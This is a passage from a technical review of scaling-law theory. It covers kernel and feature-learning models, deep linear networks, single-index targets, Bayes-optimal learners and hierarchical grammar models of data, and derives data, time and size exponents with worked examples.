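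Kramp and colleagues studied how the modes affect each other when training reuses a fixed dataset and random noise disturbs the weights. Each mode's progress depends on the response of all the others, so slow modes hold back fast ones, and the simple sum of exponentials overestimates progress. The noise also accumulates, and the test loss eventually rises. Their loss sums the errors on all examples, so more data speeds up learning. With the loss defined this way, the best stopping time depends on the noise and the spectrum but not on n or N.

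These results differ in how rigorously they have been established. Kramp and colleagues use mean-field methods from physics and check them by simulation, as do Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan. Bordelon and Mori start from an equation that is exact for Gaussian features, then approximate it for long runs. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues, 2025) recovers the results of both the dynamical model and the 4+3 phases from a single calculation with limited data, limited features and SGD noise, but does not fully prove the first step of that calculation. Lin and colleagues prove their bounds, and *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) proves bounds that describe the loss of SGD over time.

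All these models assume a power-law spectrum. In *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) proved that if Gaussian data have such a spectrum with exponent a above 1, the exponent stays the same, up to logarithmic factors, after a random projection and a polynomial activation function. Rectified linear units behaved similarly in their experiments, but the proof does not cover them. They also measured the spectrum of CIFAR-10 images as the images passed through real networks. The power law held in every layer, but its exponent depended on the architecture and on training. The exponent was 1.35 for the images, between 1.13 and 1.34 in the layers of an untrained ResNet, and 1.40 in the ResNet's last layer after training.

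## Models that learn their own features, 2019 to 2026

The models described so far derive their exponents from a fixed spectrum, but training a real network changes its features and therefore its spectrum. Proofs and experiments since 2019 show how much a theory misses by ignoring this change. Theorists have solved a few models in which the features do change, which sometimes makes the exponents larger.

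### Where fixed features fall short

In *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, Yehudai and Shamir (2019) proved that approximating even one rectified linear unit, max(0, w·x + c), with random features can require exponentially many features or exponentially large weights. They studied weighted sums of random features, including features from a deep network with random weights, on d independent Gaussian inputs. For some w of norm d² and some c, the squared error can be 1/50 or less only if the number of features times the largest weight in the sum is exponential in d. Gradient descent on a single trainable unit learns such targets easily. Networks whose features barely change during training can still learn polynomials, but the width in Yehudai and Shamir's proof grows exponentially with the polynomial's degree.

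Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, measured the gap for a simpler target, the quadratic function xᵀBx, where B is a d-by-d matrix with no negative eigenvalues. They compared three ways of training a network of m hidden units with quadratic activations on unlimited data: training only the output weights, training the linearised network, and training the network itself. Their formulas give numerical errors, as fractions of the target's variance, for the case where B has eigenvalue 1 in a tenth of the directions and 0 in the rest.

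| What is trained | m = 0.1·d | m = d | m far above d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output weights only | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Linearised network | 0.82 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole network | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The linearised network fits the target along m random directions, most of which are useless. The trained network turns its m units towards the leading eigenvectors of B, which is enough for this target. The trained network's advantage disappears once m reaches d, but Ghorbani and colleagues expect it to persist in wider networks for higher-degree polynomials.

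On images, kernels do much better than these results suggest. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, explain this with a model in which the target depends on only d₀ of the d input directions and the inputs vary r² times as much along those directions as along the others. A kernel that treats all directions alike then behaves as if the input had

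d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²)

dimensions, and it needs about d_eff^k examples to learn a polynomial of degree k. With d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16, a polynomial of degree 4 takes about 10^12 examples if the inputs vary equally in all directions. If r² is 64 or more, d_eff falls to 16 and the number drops to about 65,000. Kernels thus do well when the directions that matter for the labels are also those in which the inputs vary most.

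In images, both the labels and most of the variation depend on coarse, low-frequency patterns. To test whether this explains why kernels can match neural networks on images, Ghorbani and colleagues added high-frequency noise to the Fashion-MNIST training and test sets. Without noise, kernels and a two-layer network of 4,096 units had similar accuracy. As the noise increased, the kernels' accuracy fell much faster than the network's. The same happened when they replaced the low frequencies with noise, on Fashion-MNIST and, with convolutional networks, on CIFAR-10.

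### The exponents of networks and their kernels

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) compared whole learning curves in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, because a difference in accuracy at one dataset size doesn't show a difference in scaling. They trained a small convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5M, and trained its kernels with the same optimiser settings. They scaled the weights by 1/√width so that the network and its kernels would coincide at infinite width.

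| Predictor | Data exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| NTK at infinite width | 0.213 | 26 times |
| NTK of the finite network before training | 0.185 | 42 times |
| NTK after training on 16,000 images | 0.103 | about 840 times |
| NTK after training on 64,000 images | 0.097 | about 1,270 times |

Changing the optimiser, the step size or the width moved the network's exponent only between 0.26 and 0.33, always above the infinite kernel's.

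The last two rows show that the network's features have to keep improving as the dataset grows, and that this improvement is part of the exponent. Kernel theory therefore can't be repaired simply by assuming that the network learns good features early and then acts as a kernel method. The kernel from 64,000 images was more accurate than the one from 16,000, but neither improved quickly with more data. A kernel taken from a network trained on all n images, and then fitted to the same images, matched the network at every n. The features also improve throughout a single run. The kernel hardly changed for about the first 140 batches, but after that its error fell roughly as a power of training time. It showed no sign of settling after a few epochs, as earlier work had suggested it would.

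When Vyas and colleagues widened a network trained on 4,000 images, its error first fell, then rose towards the error of the infinite-width kernel. They used a small image task and another on house numbers, and they do not claim that every dataset behaves this way. But the result shows that the infinite-width limit used in earlier theory can have a higher error than the finite network it approximates.

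### Two limits of infinite width

That limit depends on the factor in front of the output as well as on the width. The linear network used earlier to explain the NTK shows why. It has m hidden units, one input x = 1 and the target 1. Now write its output as

f = (s/m)·Σ_j r_j·w_j

The choice s = √m gives the earlier factor 1/√m, and s = 1 gives 1/m. With step size m/s², the output initially changes at the same speed for every s, and gradient flow gives

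df/dt = K·(1 − f)
dK/dt = (4/s²)·f·(1 − f)

where K is the average of r_j² + w_j². Dividing the second equation by the first shows that K² − 4f²/s² stays constant. If the network starts at K = 2 and f = 0, it ends at f = 1 with

K = 2·√(1 + 1/s²)

When s = √m, K hardly changes in a wide network, as before. When s = 1, K rises from 2 to 2.83 at any width, because width affects the change only through s. In 2019 Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach likewise traced lazy training to the scale of the output and showed that it can occur in models of any size.

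Both factors give an infinite-width limit, but for different reasons. With 1/√m, many tiny weight changes add up, and the limit is a kernel method. With 1/m, each weight has to move by an amount of order 1, but the output is an average over hidden units, which converges as the number of units grows. The limit is a probability distribution over a unit's weights, and this distribution changes during training. Physicists call such a description a mean-field theory.

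Deeper networks need different scaling factors in different layers. Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out in 2021 which factors let the features in every layer change by a constant amount at any width. They also proved that, in a broad family of scalings, every stable limit that learns anything is either a kernel method or a feature-learning limit, but not both. The feature-learning limit is closer to practice but harder to solve, because its equations are nonlinear.

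### Deep linear networks

The simplest solvable case is the deep linear network, which has no activation functions. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli analysed these networks in 2014. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by one matrix and then another, so it can represent only linear functions, but its training is nonlinear.

Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The target, itself a matrix, then splits into independent modes, each of which takes one direction of the input to one direction of the output with a strength v. If training starts from small weights already aligned with these modes, the network's strength in each mode is a product u = p·q, with one factor from each layer. If the two factors start equal, gradient flow on the loss ½(v − u)² gives an equation of the same form as in Nam and colleagues' model of skills, with the strength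 of a mode in place of the frequency of a skill:

du/dt = 2u·(v − u)

Each mode therefore follows an S-shaped curve. A mode with starting value u₀ and final strength v reaches half its final strength at t = ln(v/u₀ − 1)/(2v). For u₀ = 0.001, that time is 3.5 for a mode of strength 1, 6.2 for strength 0.5 and 23 for strength 0.1. A one-layer network on the same data would learn half of every mode by t = 0.69.

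A power law in the strengths gives a power law in the loss. Let the target power be v_i² = i^(-b). Apart from a logarithm, mode i appears at a time proportional to 1/v_i = i^(b/2), so by time t the network has learned about t^(2/b) modes. The rest have a total power of

(t^(2/b))^(-(b−1)), so α_t = 2(b − 1)/b

For b = 1.4, the exponent is 0.57. The one-layer network's loss would instead fall exponentially, because all its modes decay at the same rate. Training two layers makes the network learn the modes at different times, so a scaling law in time does not require a power-law spectrum in the inputs. If the hidden layer has only N units, the network can learn at most N modes, which gives α_N = b − 1.

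### Targets with a few relevant directions

A network with activation functions can also need fewer examples than a kernel method. The standard test uses a single-index target, a function σ(w*·x) that depends on only one direction w* of the input x. Multi-index targets depend on several directions. Ghorbani and colleagues (2020) cite a proof that, for a single-unit target with d isotropic inputs, a network with one hidden unit needs about d·log d examples, or roughly 7,000 for d = 1,000. The corresponding kernel method's error stays above some positive constant if the number of examples grows only as a power of d, however large the power.

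The network's difficulty is to find the direction. In d dimensions, a random starting direction has a squared overlap u of only about 1/d with w*. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, describe how the overlap grows for the activation h₄(z) = (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/√24 and a target of strength v. While u is small,

du/dt ≈ 8v·u², so u(t) = 1/(1/u₀ − 8v·t)

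For d = 1,000 and v = 1, this solution diverges at t = 125. The squared overlap is only 0.01 after 90% of that time and 0.1 after 99%. The loss stays flat during the search and then drops suddenly.

The length of the search depends on the information exponent, q. This is the lowest degree that appears when the activation function is written as a sum of Hermite polynomials, a standard family suited to Gaussian inputs. For h₄, q is 4. If q is above 2, SGD with a new example at every step needs about d^(q−1) examples. A kernel method needs about d^D, where D is the highest degree. For a function with degrees from 4 to 10 and d = 100, that is about 10^6 examples for SGD and 10^20 for the kernel method, ignoring constants and logarithms. SGD needs fewer because, once the network has found the direction, it no longer has to search the whole d-dimensional space for every component of the function.

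### Feature learning with a power-law spectrum

These examples show that learned features can save an enormous number of examples in high dimensions, but a scaling exponent is about what happens when a resource keeps growing. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, asked when feature learning improves the exponents themselves. They extended their fixed-feature dynamical model, in which the learner fits a target with N random mixtures of the eigenfunctions of an infinitely wide network's kernel. In the new model the mixtures change as well:

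f(x, t) = (1/N)·w(t)·A(t)·ψ(x)

Here ψ(x) is the vector of eigenfunctions, the matrix A(t) mixes them into N features, and w(t) is the vector of output weights. SGD trains both w and A, and a constant γ sets how fast A trains relative to w. Setting γ = 0 fixes the features and recovers the earlier model.

With ordinary gradient descent on A, the learner could use every eigenfunction, so even a model with N = 1 could fit the whole target. Bordelon and colleagues therefore project each update of A so that the features stay within the space spanned by the original N mixtures. Feature learning in this model only changes how strongly each part of that space contributes.

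One model divides tasks into three kinds by how difficult the target is for the initial kernel. The kernel's spectrum is λ_i = i^(-a) with a above 1, and the target's power in mode i is i^(-b).

- **Hard tasks** have b below a + 1. The target's kernel norm, the sum of v_i²/λ_i, is infinite.
- **Easy tasks** have b between a + 1 and 2a.
- **Super-easy tasks** have b above both a + 1 and 2a. Here SGD noise limits the best use of compute.

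Feature learning improves the exponent only for hard tasks, where the target function has infinite norm. To fit such a target, the weights must grow without limit as the model learns more modes. Larger weights make the kernel larger, which speeds up the learning of the remaining modes. For easy tasks, the weights settle at a finite size, so feature learning speeds up training by at most a constant factor.

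A self-consistent calculation gives the new exponent. Suppose the loss falls as t^(-χ) with χ below 1. Bordelon and colleagues show that the kernel then grows as t^(1−χ), and that the loss is approximately

Σ_i v_i²·exp(−λ_i·[t + γ·t^(2−χ)])

up to constants. When t is large, the second term in the bracket dominates, and the model has learned the modes up to k = t^((2−χ)/a). The remaining power is k^(-(b−1)), which must itself fall as t^(-χ), so

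χ = (2 − χ)·(b − 1)/a, which gives χ = 2(b − 1)/(a + b − 1)

This is below 1, as assumed, exactly when b is below a + 1. Otherwise the first term dominates and the old exponent returns.

| Task | Time exponent, fixed features | Time exponent, learned features | Compute exponent, fixed | Compute exponent, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | (b−1)/a | 2(b−1)/(a+b−1) | (b−1)/(a+1) | 2(b−1)/(a+b+1) |
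| Easy | (b−1)/a | same | 1 − 1/b | same |
| Super-easy | (b−1)/a, until SGD noise dominates | same | 1 − 1/(2a) | same |

For a = 1.5 and b = 1.4, a hard task, the time exponent rises from 0.27 to 0.42 and the compute exponent from 0.16 to 0.21. Halving the loss then takes about 29 times the compute instead of 76 times. The gain is larger for harder tasks, and the time exponent nearly doubles as b approaches 1. The faster law begins only at a time of about γ^(-1/(1−χ)), so a nearly lazy network follows the slower law for a long time.

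The exponent for model size stays at b − 1 for hard tasks, since N features still can't represent more than about N modes. Because training needs fewer steps, the best division of compute shifts towards larger models, whose size now grows as C^(2/(a+b+1)) instead of C^(1/(a+1)). Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of Hoffmann's data, which corresponds to a = 0.95 with fixed features, just outside the range of the formulas, now gives a = 1.54 and b = 1.35, a hard task within the range. This is weak evidence, because two adjustable numbers can match almost any two exponents. Testing the theory properly would require measuring a and b separately.

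Bordelon and colleagues ran such a test on an artificial problem. They trained four-layer networks of width 512 to fit functions on a circle, where waves of frequency k are the eigenfunctions of the initial kernel. A target with amplitudes k^(-q) has b = 2q, and using the p-th power of a rectified linear unit as the activation function gives a = 2p. The predicted time exponent closely matched the measured one whether they varied the target or the activation function.

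The theory described training on MNIST-1M, an enlarged set of handwritten digits, very well. On the image set CIFAR-5M, the loss first followed the predicted law but then fell faster. For the ResNet kernel with a = 2 and b = 1.15, the new formula raises the compute exponent only from 0.05 to 0.07. Bordelon and colleagues suspect that real networks learn features that are not combinations of their initial ones, which their model rules out. The model also assumes squared loss and plain SGD, whereas language models use cross-entropy and adaptive optimisers.

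Two further predictions should be easier to test. The first is that SGD noise should have little effect on hard tasks, as recent experiments on one-pass training have found. The second is that an architecture with a better exponent than another in the lazy regime should keep that advantage when features change, because the exponent with changing features always rises with the lazy one. Researchers could then use kernels to compare architectures, even though the exponents predicted from the kernels would be wrong.

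### Two-layer networks that find new directions

A network with trainable hidden units can also find features that no reweighting of its initial ones would provide. Ren and colleagues proved a scaling law for such a network. A teacher network with P hidden units labels isotropic Gaussian inputs:

y = Σ_i v_i·σ(w_i*·x), with v_i proportional to i^(-b/2)

The teacher's directions w_i* are perpendicular to each other, so unit i contributes power proportional to i^(-b) to the target, where b > 1. The activation function is symmetric around zero and has an information exponent q above 2. A student network of width N trains both layers by SGD, using each example once.

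Finding each teacher unit is a single-index problem with its own plateau and sudden drop, and the plateau lasts for a time proportional to 1/v_i = i^(b/2). For b = 1.6, the tenth unit takes about 6 times as long to appear as the first, and the hundredth about 40 times as long. By time t the student has found about t^(2/b) units, and the loss is the power of the rest. Apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the dimension,

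L ≈ t^(-2(b−1)/b) + N^(-(b−1))

Both exponents are the same as in the deep linear network.

Michaud and colleagues assumed abrupt skills that add up to a smooth curve, and Nam and colleagues derived the abruptness for skills built into their model. Here the student has to discover the skills, and its units could interfere, for instance by learning the same teacher unit. Ren and colleagues proved that this rarely happens if the student starts from very small weights. The student's units then hardly affect each other during the search, and once one of them has learned a teacher unit, that teacher unit no longer contributes to the error or attracts the others. The student needs only slightly more units than there are directions to learn, and its spare units stay close to zero. An earlier proof for the same kind of target trained the layers separately and required a far wider student.

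The exponent for the number of examples differs from the exponent for training time. Single-example updates are noisy, so SGD needs a step size proportional to v_i to learn a weak teacher unit i reliably. Learning unit i therefore takes a number of examples proportional to i^b rather than i^(b/2), and the data exponent is (b − 1)/b. Noisy kernel regression with the best ridge penalty has the same exponent, although the mechanism differs.

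In simulations with 2,048 inputs, 1,024 teacher units and b = 1.6, Ren and colleagues compared the lowest loss for a given amount of compute C with the predicted scaling of C^(-1/3). The loss fell slightly faster than predicted because the teacher had a finite number of units. These runs used gradient descent on the exact expected loss, so they test the time and width laws but not the data law.

Quadratic activations have an information exponent of 2, which shortens the search. A student with quadratic units computes xᵀGx for some matrix G. If G starts aligned with the target matrix B, its strength u in each eigenvector follows du/dt = 2u·(v − u) in suitable units of time, where v is B's strength in that eigenvector. This is the deep linear equation, and from a start of about 1/d its plateau lasts for a time of order log d, compared with order d for h₄. From a random start the directions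 interact, and the equation becomes a matrix equation. Gérard Ben Arous and colleagues analysed it in 2025 for teachers with power-law weights, and derived scaling laws in time, data and width. The same year Leonardo Defilippis and colleagues studied quadratic networks trained with weight decay on a fixed dataset. They found several regimes with different data exponents, separated by plateaus, and showed that each regime produces a distinct pattern in the spectrum of the trained weights. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) also attributes plateaus, outlying eigenvalues and scaling laws to a single mechanism, in which the network learns features one after another.

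### The best possible learner

A scaling exponent could be small because of gradient descent or because of the data. Calculating the error of the best possible learner can help separate the two. Nguyen and Barbier (2026) did this in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, for a teacher network whose number of hidden units P grows in proportion to the number of inputs d. The learner is given everything about the teacher except its hidden weights. It predicts by averaging over all the weights compatible with n noisy examples, which gives the lowest possible average squared error.

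Even this learner acquires the teacher's units one at a time. It can recover unit i only if

(n/d)·v_i²/(Δ + ε) > λ_σ

where Δ is the variance of the label noise, ε the current test error and λ_σ a threshold that depends on the activation function. Below the threshold the data contain no usable information about the unit's direction, and above it the learner's overlap with the unit jumps to a finite value. The test error therefore falls in a staircase.

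The exponent follows from the number of recoverable units, k. With v_i² proportional to i^(-b), the threshold gives k ∝ (n/d)^(1/b). Each of these units has about d weights to estimate and adds an error of order d/n, so together they add

k·d/n ∝ (n/d)^(-(b−1)/b)

After the learner has found k units, the missing ones have a total power of order k^(-(b−1)), which is of order (n/d)^(-(b−1)/b). Once n exceeds about P^b·d, the learner has found all P units and the error falls as 1/n. For P = 100, d = 200 and b = 2, the error falls as n^(-1/2) up to roughly 2 million examples and as 1/n beyond that.

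Ren's version of SGD has the same data exponent, (b − 1)/b, so in these models a better algorithm can't make the loss fall as a faster power of n. It could still need far less data. For the activation h₄, the number of examples SGD needs grows at least as fast as d³, while the best learner needs a number proportional to d.

Nguyen and Barbier also trained students with the Adam optimiser. The best width for each dataset size was close to k, the number of recoverable units, and students of that width followed both predicted power laws. Wider students did worse because their extra units had nothing recoverable left to learn and fitted noise instead.

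The derivation is not rigorous. It assumes, for example, that different units barely interact once the data are taken into account. Simulations agree with the formulas, but they started with the recoverable units set to the teacher's values, so they confirm the error of the best learner without showing that an algorithm could reach it from a random start.

If the teacher has two hidden layers, both with width proportional to d, nothing is learnable until n is of the order of the first layer's width times d. Above that scale the error falls as 1/n, whatever the power law in the output weights. The one-layer teacher's slow exponent comes from units that are hard to detect individually, whereas in the deeper teacher even the weak second-layer units depend on a first layer that the learner recovers all at once. A hierarchy of output weights is therefore not enough to explain slow scaling in deeper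 networks.

### Exact solutions and scaling arguments

These solutions all depend on special assumptions, such as perpendicular teacher units or features confined to their initial span. Rubin and colleagues give up exact curves to treat more realistic architectures. They assume the network's weights follow the probability distribution that long, noisy training with weight decay would produce, and estimate how many examples the network needs before it can learn a target at all.

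One lower bound on the number of training examples uses the probability p that a network with random weights agrees with the target. Each example can multiply the odds of agreement by at most a constant factor on average, so learning takes at least on the order of −log p examples. If p is e^(-1000), that is at least on the order of 1,000 examples, provided the noise level is fixed.

The estimate of p, the probability that a random network agrees with the target, comes from comparing a few ways this agreement could arise. The units of a layer can stay random, the whole layer can amplify one useful direction, or a few units can specialise in a feature. Each combination of these patterns across the layers gives a value of −log p, and the combination with the smallest value provides the estimate and predicts how the network will learn. The calculation fits on a sheet of paper and reproduces known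 exponents for how the required number of examples grows with input dimension and width. It also extends to three-layer networks, convolutional networks and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that combine information from different tokens).

Rubin and colleagues' method predicts when learning becomes possible but not how the loss falls afterwards, and its estimate depends on their having considered the most favourable pattern. The exact solutions avoid both limitations but lack the method's advantages.

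| Model | Inputs | What changes in training | Time exponent | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bordelon and colleagues, hard tasks | power-law spectrum | weighting of initial features | 2(b−1)/(a+b−1) | b−1 | as for time, in one pass |
| Ren and colleagues | isotropic | directions of hidden units | 2(b−1)/b | b−1 | (b−1)/b |
| Nguyen and Barbier | isotropic | no training process | none | b−1 | (b−1)/b |
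| Rubin and colleagues | various | pattern chosen by cost | none | none | threshold only |

None of these models combines a realistic input spectrum with hidden units that find new directions. The two cannot simply be added together, because the spectrum also determines how much a network gains by finding those directions. In the 2020 model by Ghorbani and colleagues, the network's advantage over kernels shrinks as the inputs vary more along the relevant directions. The laws for two-layer networks also take b as given. Nobody can calculate b from the labels of a real dataset, as one can for a fixed kernel, because the relevant features are unknown until a network has learned them.

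The solved targets are also sums of separate parts. In a real task, some features are probably useful mainly for building other features, and a network may have to learn them in several layers. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) studies this case with a solvable hierarchical model. Other theorists have approached it by giving the data themselves a hierarchical structure, which gives deeper networks an advantage.

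## Models of how data is structured, 2023 to 2026

Most of the models so far produce a power law in the loss because they assume one in the data, and none explains where the assumed law comes from. From 2023, Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and their co-authors looked for an explanation in the data. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025), Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues argue that if scaling laws are universal across architectures, their cause must lie in the data. The group first built artificial data with a known structure, then looked for the same structure in real text.

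### A grammar with synonyms

In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) introduced the Random Hierarchy Model, a family of artificial classification tasks with hierarchically structured data. A picture of a person has this kind of structure, since it contains a face, the face contains eyes and a mouth, and these consist of edges. Each task is a context-free grammar, a set of rules that replace a symbol with a string of other symbols, regardless of the symbols around it.

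1. The class label is the top symbol. At each of L levels, every symbol becomes a group of s symbols from the level below, so the finished input has d = s^L symbols.
2. Every symbol has m possible groups, all equally likely. These groups are synonyms.
3. No group belongs to two different symbols, so the input determines the class.
4. Each level has v symbols. Chance decides which groups belong to which symbol, and the rules then stay fixed.

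Here is a small grammar with two classes, L = 2, s = 2, m = 2 and v = 3.

| Symbol | Possible groups |
|---|---|
| Class 1 | AB or AC |
| Class 2 | BA or CB |
| A | xy or zx |
| B | yy or xz |
| C | zz or yx |

Class 1 can become AB, A can become xy, and B can become yy, which gives the input xyyy. Replacing xy with its synonym zx gives zxyy, which also belongs to class 1. Each class has 8 inputs.

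The training data contain only the four letters and the class, not A, B or C. The learner can still identify the synonyms by counting how often each second pair comes from class 1.

| Second pair | Share from class 1 | Hidden symbol |
|---|---|---|
| xy or zx | 0% | A |
| yy or xz | 50% | B |
| zz or yx | 100% | C |

Pairs with equal shares are synonyms. (The first pair alone would not separate B from C, because both occur only in class 2 in that position.) Once the learner treats synonyms alike, it has four strings of two symbols to classify instead of 16 strings of four letters. In a deeper grammar, it can repeat the procedure level by level until it reaches the class.

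### How many examples the hierarchy costs

In a random grammar, the shares differ between hidden symbols only by chance, and the learner needs enough examples to see the differences. Take a grammar with c classes. Starting from one class, L successive choices among m options give m^L routes to the groups at a given position. There are m·v possible groups, so each receives about m^L/(m·v) routes, and by the central limit theorem this number varies between groups by a relative amount of

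signal ≈ √(m·v/m^L)

Among n training examples, about n/(c·m·v) combine a given class with a given group, so the learner's count has a relative error of

noise ≈ √(c·m·v/n)

The signal exceeds the noise when

n > c·m^L

The vocabulary size v cancels. In experiments with convolutional networks of L + 1 layers, the test error fell from near chance to near zero around this value. The number of examples needed to bring the error below a tenth of its chance level closely followed c·m^L for many combinations of m, v and L. At the same dataset size, the networks' inner layers stopped responding when synonyms were exchanged, which is evidence that the networks solve the task as the theory describes.

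For c = m = v = 8, s = 2 and L = 3, the formula gives 4,096 examples out of about 16.8 million possible inputs. In tests on two-level grammars, a network with a single hidden layer needed a fixed fraction of all possible inputs, and their number,

c·m^((d−1)/(s−1))

grows exponentially with the input length d. The deep network's requirement grows only as a power of d, because m^L = d^(ln m/ln s). Depth alone was not enough, however. Deep networks in the lazy regime also needed exponentially many examples, even when their layers matched the levels of the grammar.

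Earlier explanations of why networks avoid the curse of dimensionality do not apply here. For some settings, the grammar generates every possible string, so the inputs do not lie on a low-dimensional surface. Changing one symbol can change the class, so the target is not smooth, and the class depends on all d symbols rather than on a few directions. The network needs small groups of symbols to be correlated with the class. When Cagnetta and colleagues built grammars in which every group was equally common in all classes, deep convolutional networks performed little better than chance, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible inputs. The simplest grammar of this kind is the parity rule.

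*Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) proved that gradient descent can learn from roughly m^L examples, apart from factors that grow more slowly. The proof trains a convolutional network one layer at a time, from the bottom up. Each layer learns to predict the class from a single group by ridge regression, which is a convex problem. Its output approximates the probability of each class given that group. Synonyms have the same class probabilities, so the next layer receives almost the same input for each of them. The proof relies on a network whose layout matches the tree, and it does not cover the usual practice of training all layers together. The claim that shallow networks need exponentially many examples still rests on experiments and heuristic arguments.

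Real sentences have parse trees of different shapes. *Deep networks learn to parse uniform-depth context-free languages from local statistics* (2026) models this variation by mixing rules that produce two symbols with rules that produce three. Its experiments support the conjecture that networks with at least L layers still need only polynomially many examples.

For real images, the theory gives only a rough estimate. Assuming three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms per symbol, it predicts that learning CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, takes about 1,000 to 30,000 training examples. This is comparable with what modern networks need, but nobody counted the levels or synonyms in CIFAR-10, and a range this wide could match by chance.

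### Predicting the last symbol

The classification curve drops once, at c·m^L examples, so it is not a power law. Next-token prediction does produce a power law. Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, removed the class label and trained networks to predict the last symbol of a string from the others.

The useful correlations are now those between the last symbol and earlier groups. They weaken with distance, because symbols further apart have their lowest common ancestor higher in the tree. If that ancestor is ℓ levels up, the correlation rises above the sampling noise when

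n_ℓ = v·m^(2ℓ−1)/(1 − f), with f = m/v^(s−1)

Here f is the fraction of all possible groups that the grammar uses. The numerator counts the choices that determine the two symbols: v for the ancestor, m for its rule, and m² for each further level, one factor of m per branch. At each threshold the network can use s times as much context as before, and its loss takes another step down. Once several levels are known, the reducible loss is proportional to f^ℓ. Each level therefore costs m² times the data and multiplies the reducible loss by f, which gives

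α_D = ln(1/f)/(2·ln m)

For v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, f is 1/4 and the exponent is 1/3. The thresholds are about 340, 22,000 and 1.4 million examples. Each threshold requires 64 times as much data as the one before, and passing it eventually divides the reducible loss by four.

All rules in this grammar are equally likely, so the model does not assume a power law in frequencies. Correlations still decay as a power of distance, because each level of the tree divides the correlation by m and multiplies the distance by s. As with the skills of Michaud and colleagues, the network learns each level abruptly and the combined effect is a smooth law, but the levels differ in depth instead of frequency.

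The learning curves of transformers on three-level grammars showed the predicted steps, and models with a shortened context stopped improving where predicted. The evidence for the exponent itself is weaker, because the curve reaches its limiting slope late and experiments with three or four levels can show only the beginning of a power law. In the example above, Cagnetta and Wyart's upper bound on the loss implies that the reducible part falls by factors of 2.2, 3.0 and 3.7 over the three steps after the first, still short of the limiting factor of 4.

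Whether transformers learn in separate steps also depends on the kind of grammar. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026), transformers learned a sparse grammar in a single stage and a dense random grammar in two. The ratio between the durations of the two stages grew as the square of the vocabulary size.

### Rules of unequal frequency

In real data, some features are more common than others. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart, 2025) combined the hierarchy with Zipf's law, the basis of the memorisation models. At one level of the grammar, the k-th rule of each symbol has probability p_k proportional to k^(-(1+z)), while the rules at all other levels remain equally likely.

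In classification, with as many classes as symbols, the network detects the k-th rule when

n > v·m^(L−1)/p_k

If the Zipf level is the lowest, an input contains s^(L−1) groups, and the network needs to know the rule behind every one of them. The error is therefore

E = 1 − (total probability of the detected rules)^(s^(L−1))

Take z = 1, L = 2, s = 2 and v = m = 100. With a million examples, the network detects rules with p_k above 0.01. These are the seven most common rules of each symbol, which account for 92.5% of all uses. The error is 1 − 0.925², or about 0.14. As n grows, the undetected probability falls as in Hutter's model, so

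α_D = z/(1+z)

The exponent is the same as for memorisation, but the network does not memorise whole inputs, whose individual probabilities shrink exponentially with their length. The hierarchy determines where the power law starts, not its slope. The power law starts only beyond v·m^(L−1) examples, 10,000 here, and ends when the network has detected the rarest of the m rules. The learning curves of convolutional networks closely matched the predictions for several values of z and m.

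Next-token prediction gave a different result. The first step, in which the model learns how the last few symbols constrain the next one, again follows Hutter's exponent, and experiments with one-layer transformers confirmed this. But the later steps are spaced as they were with equal rules. The data needed for level ℓ still grow as m^(2ℓ) and the reducible loss still falls as f^ℓ, so the exponent remains ln(1/f)/(2·ln m) for any z.

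Classification has a single threshold for the whole hierarchy, because discovering the lowest hidden symbols makes all the levels above easier to learn. Unequal frequencies stretch the drop in error at this threshold into a power law. In next-token prediction, the loss drops once for each level. Unequal frequencies stretch every drop by the same factor, which blurs the steps and changes the irreducible loss but not the overall slope.

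Cagnetta and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on grammars that ranged from equally likely rules to a single rule per symbol at the lowest level, and the late part of each learning curve had about the predicted slope. If language resembles these grammars, word frequencies do not determine a language model's data exponent, contrary to the memorisation theories. The experiments applied Zipf's law at only one level. The group expects the same conclusion when all levels follow the law but has not derived that case.

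### A formula for real text

The grammar's exponent depends on m and f, which nobody can measure directly from an English corpus. But two consequences of the grammar are measurable: how correlations between tokens decay with distance, and how much prediction improves with longer contexts.

Cagnetta and Wyart had already used the first of these. They conjectured that a model trained on real text can use context only up to the distance at which correlations disappear in the sampling noise. In Shakespeare's plays, correlations between text characters fell as distance^(-1.4), so doubling the usable context should take 2^2.8, or about 7, times as much text. They trained transformers with different context lengths, and the losses levelled off at dataset sizes consistent with this rule on both Shakespeare and Wikipedia. The rule predicts where a learning curve flattens but not how steeply it falls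 before that.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, added the second measurement and obtained the slope. In their theory, n is the number of training tokens and h is a number of preceding tokens.

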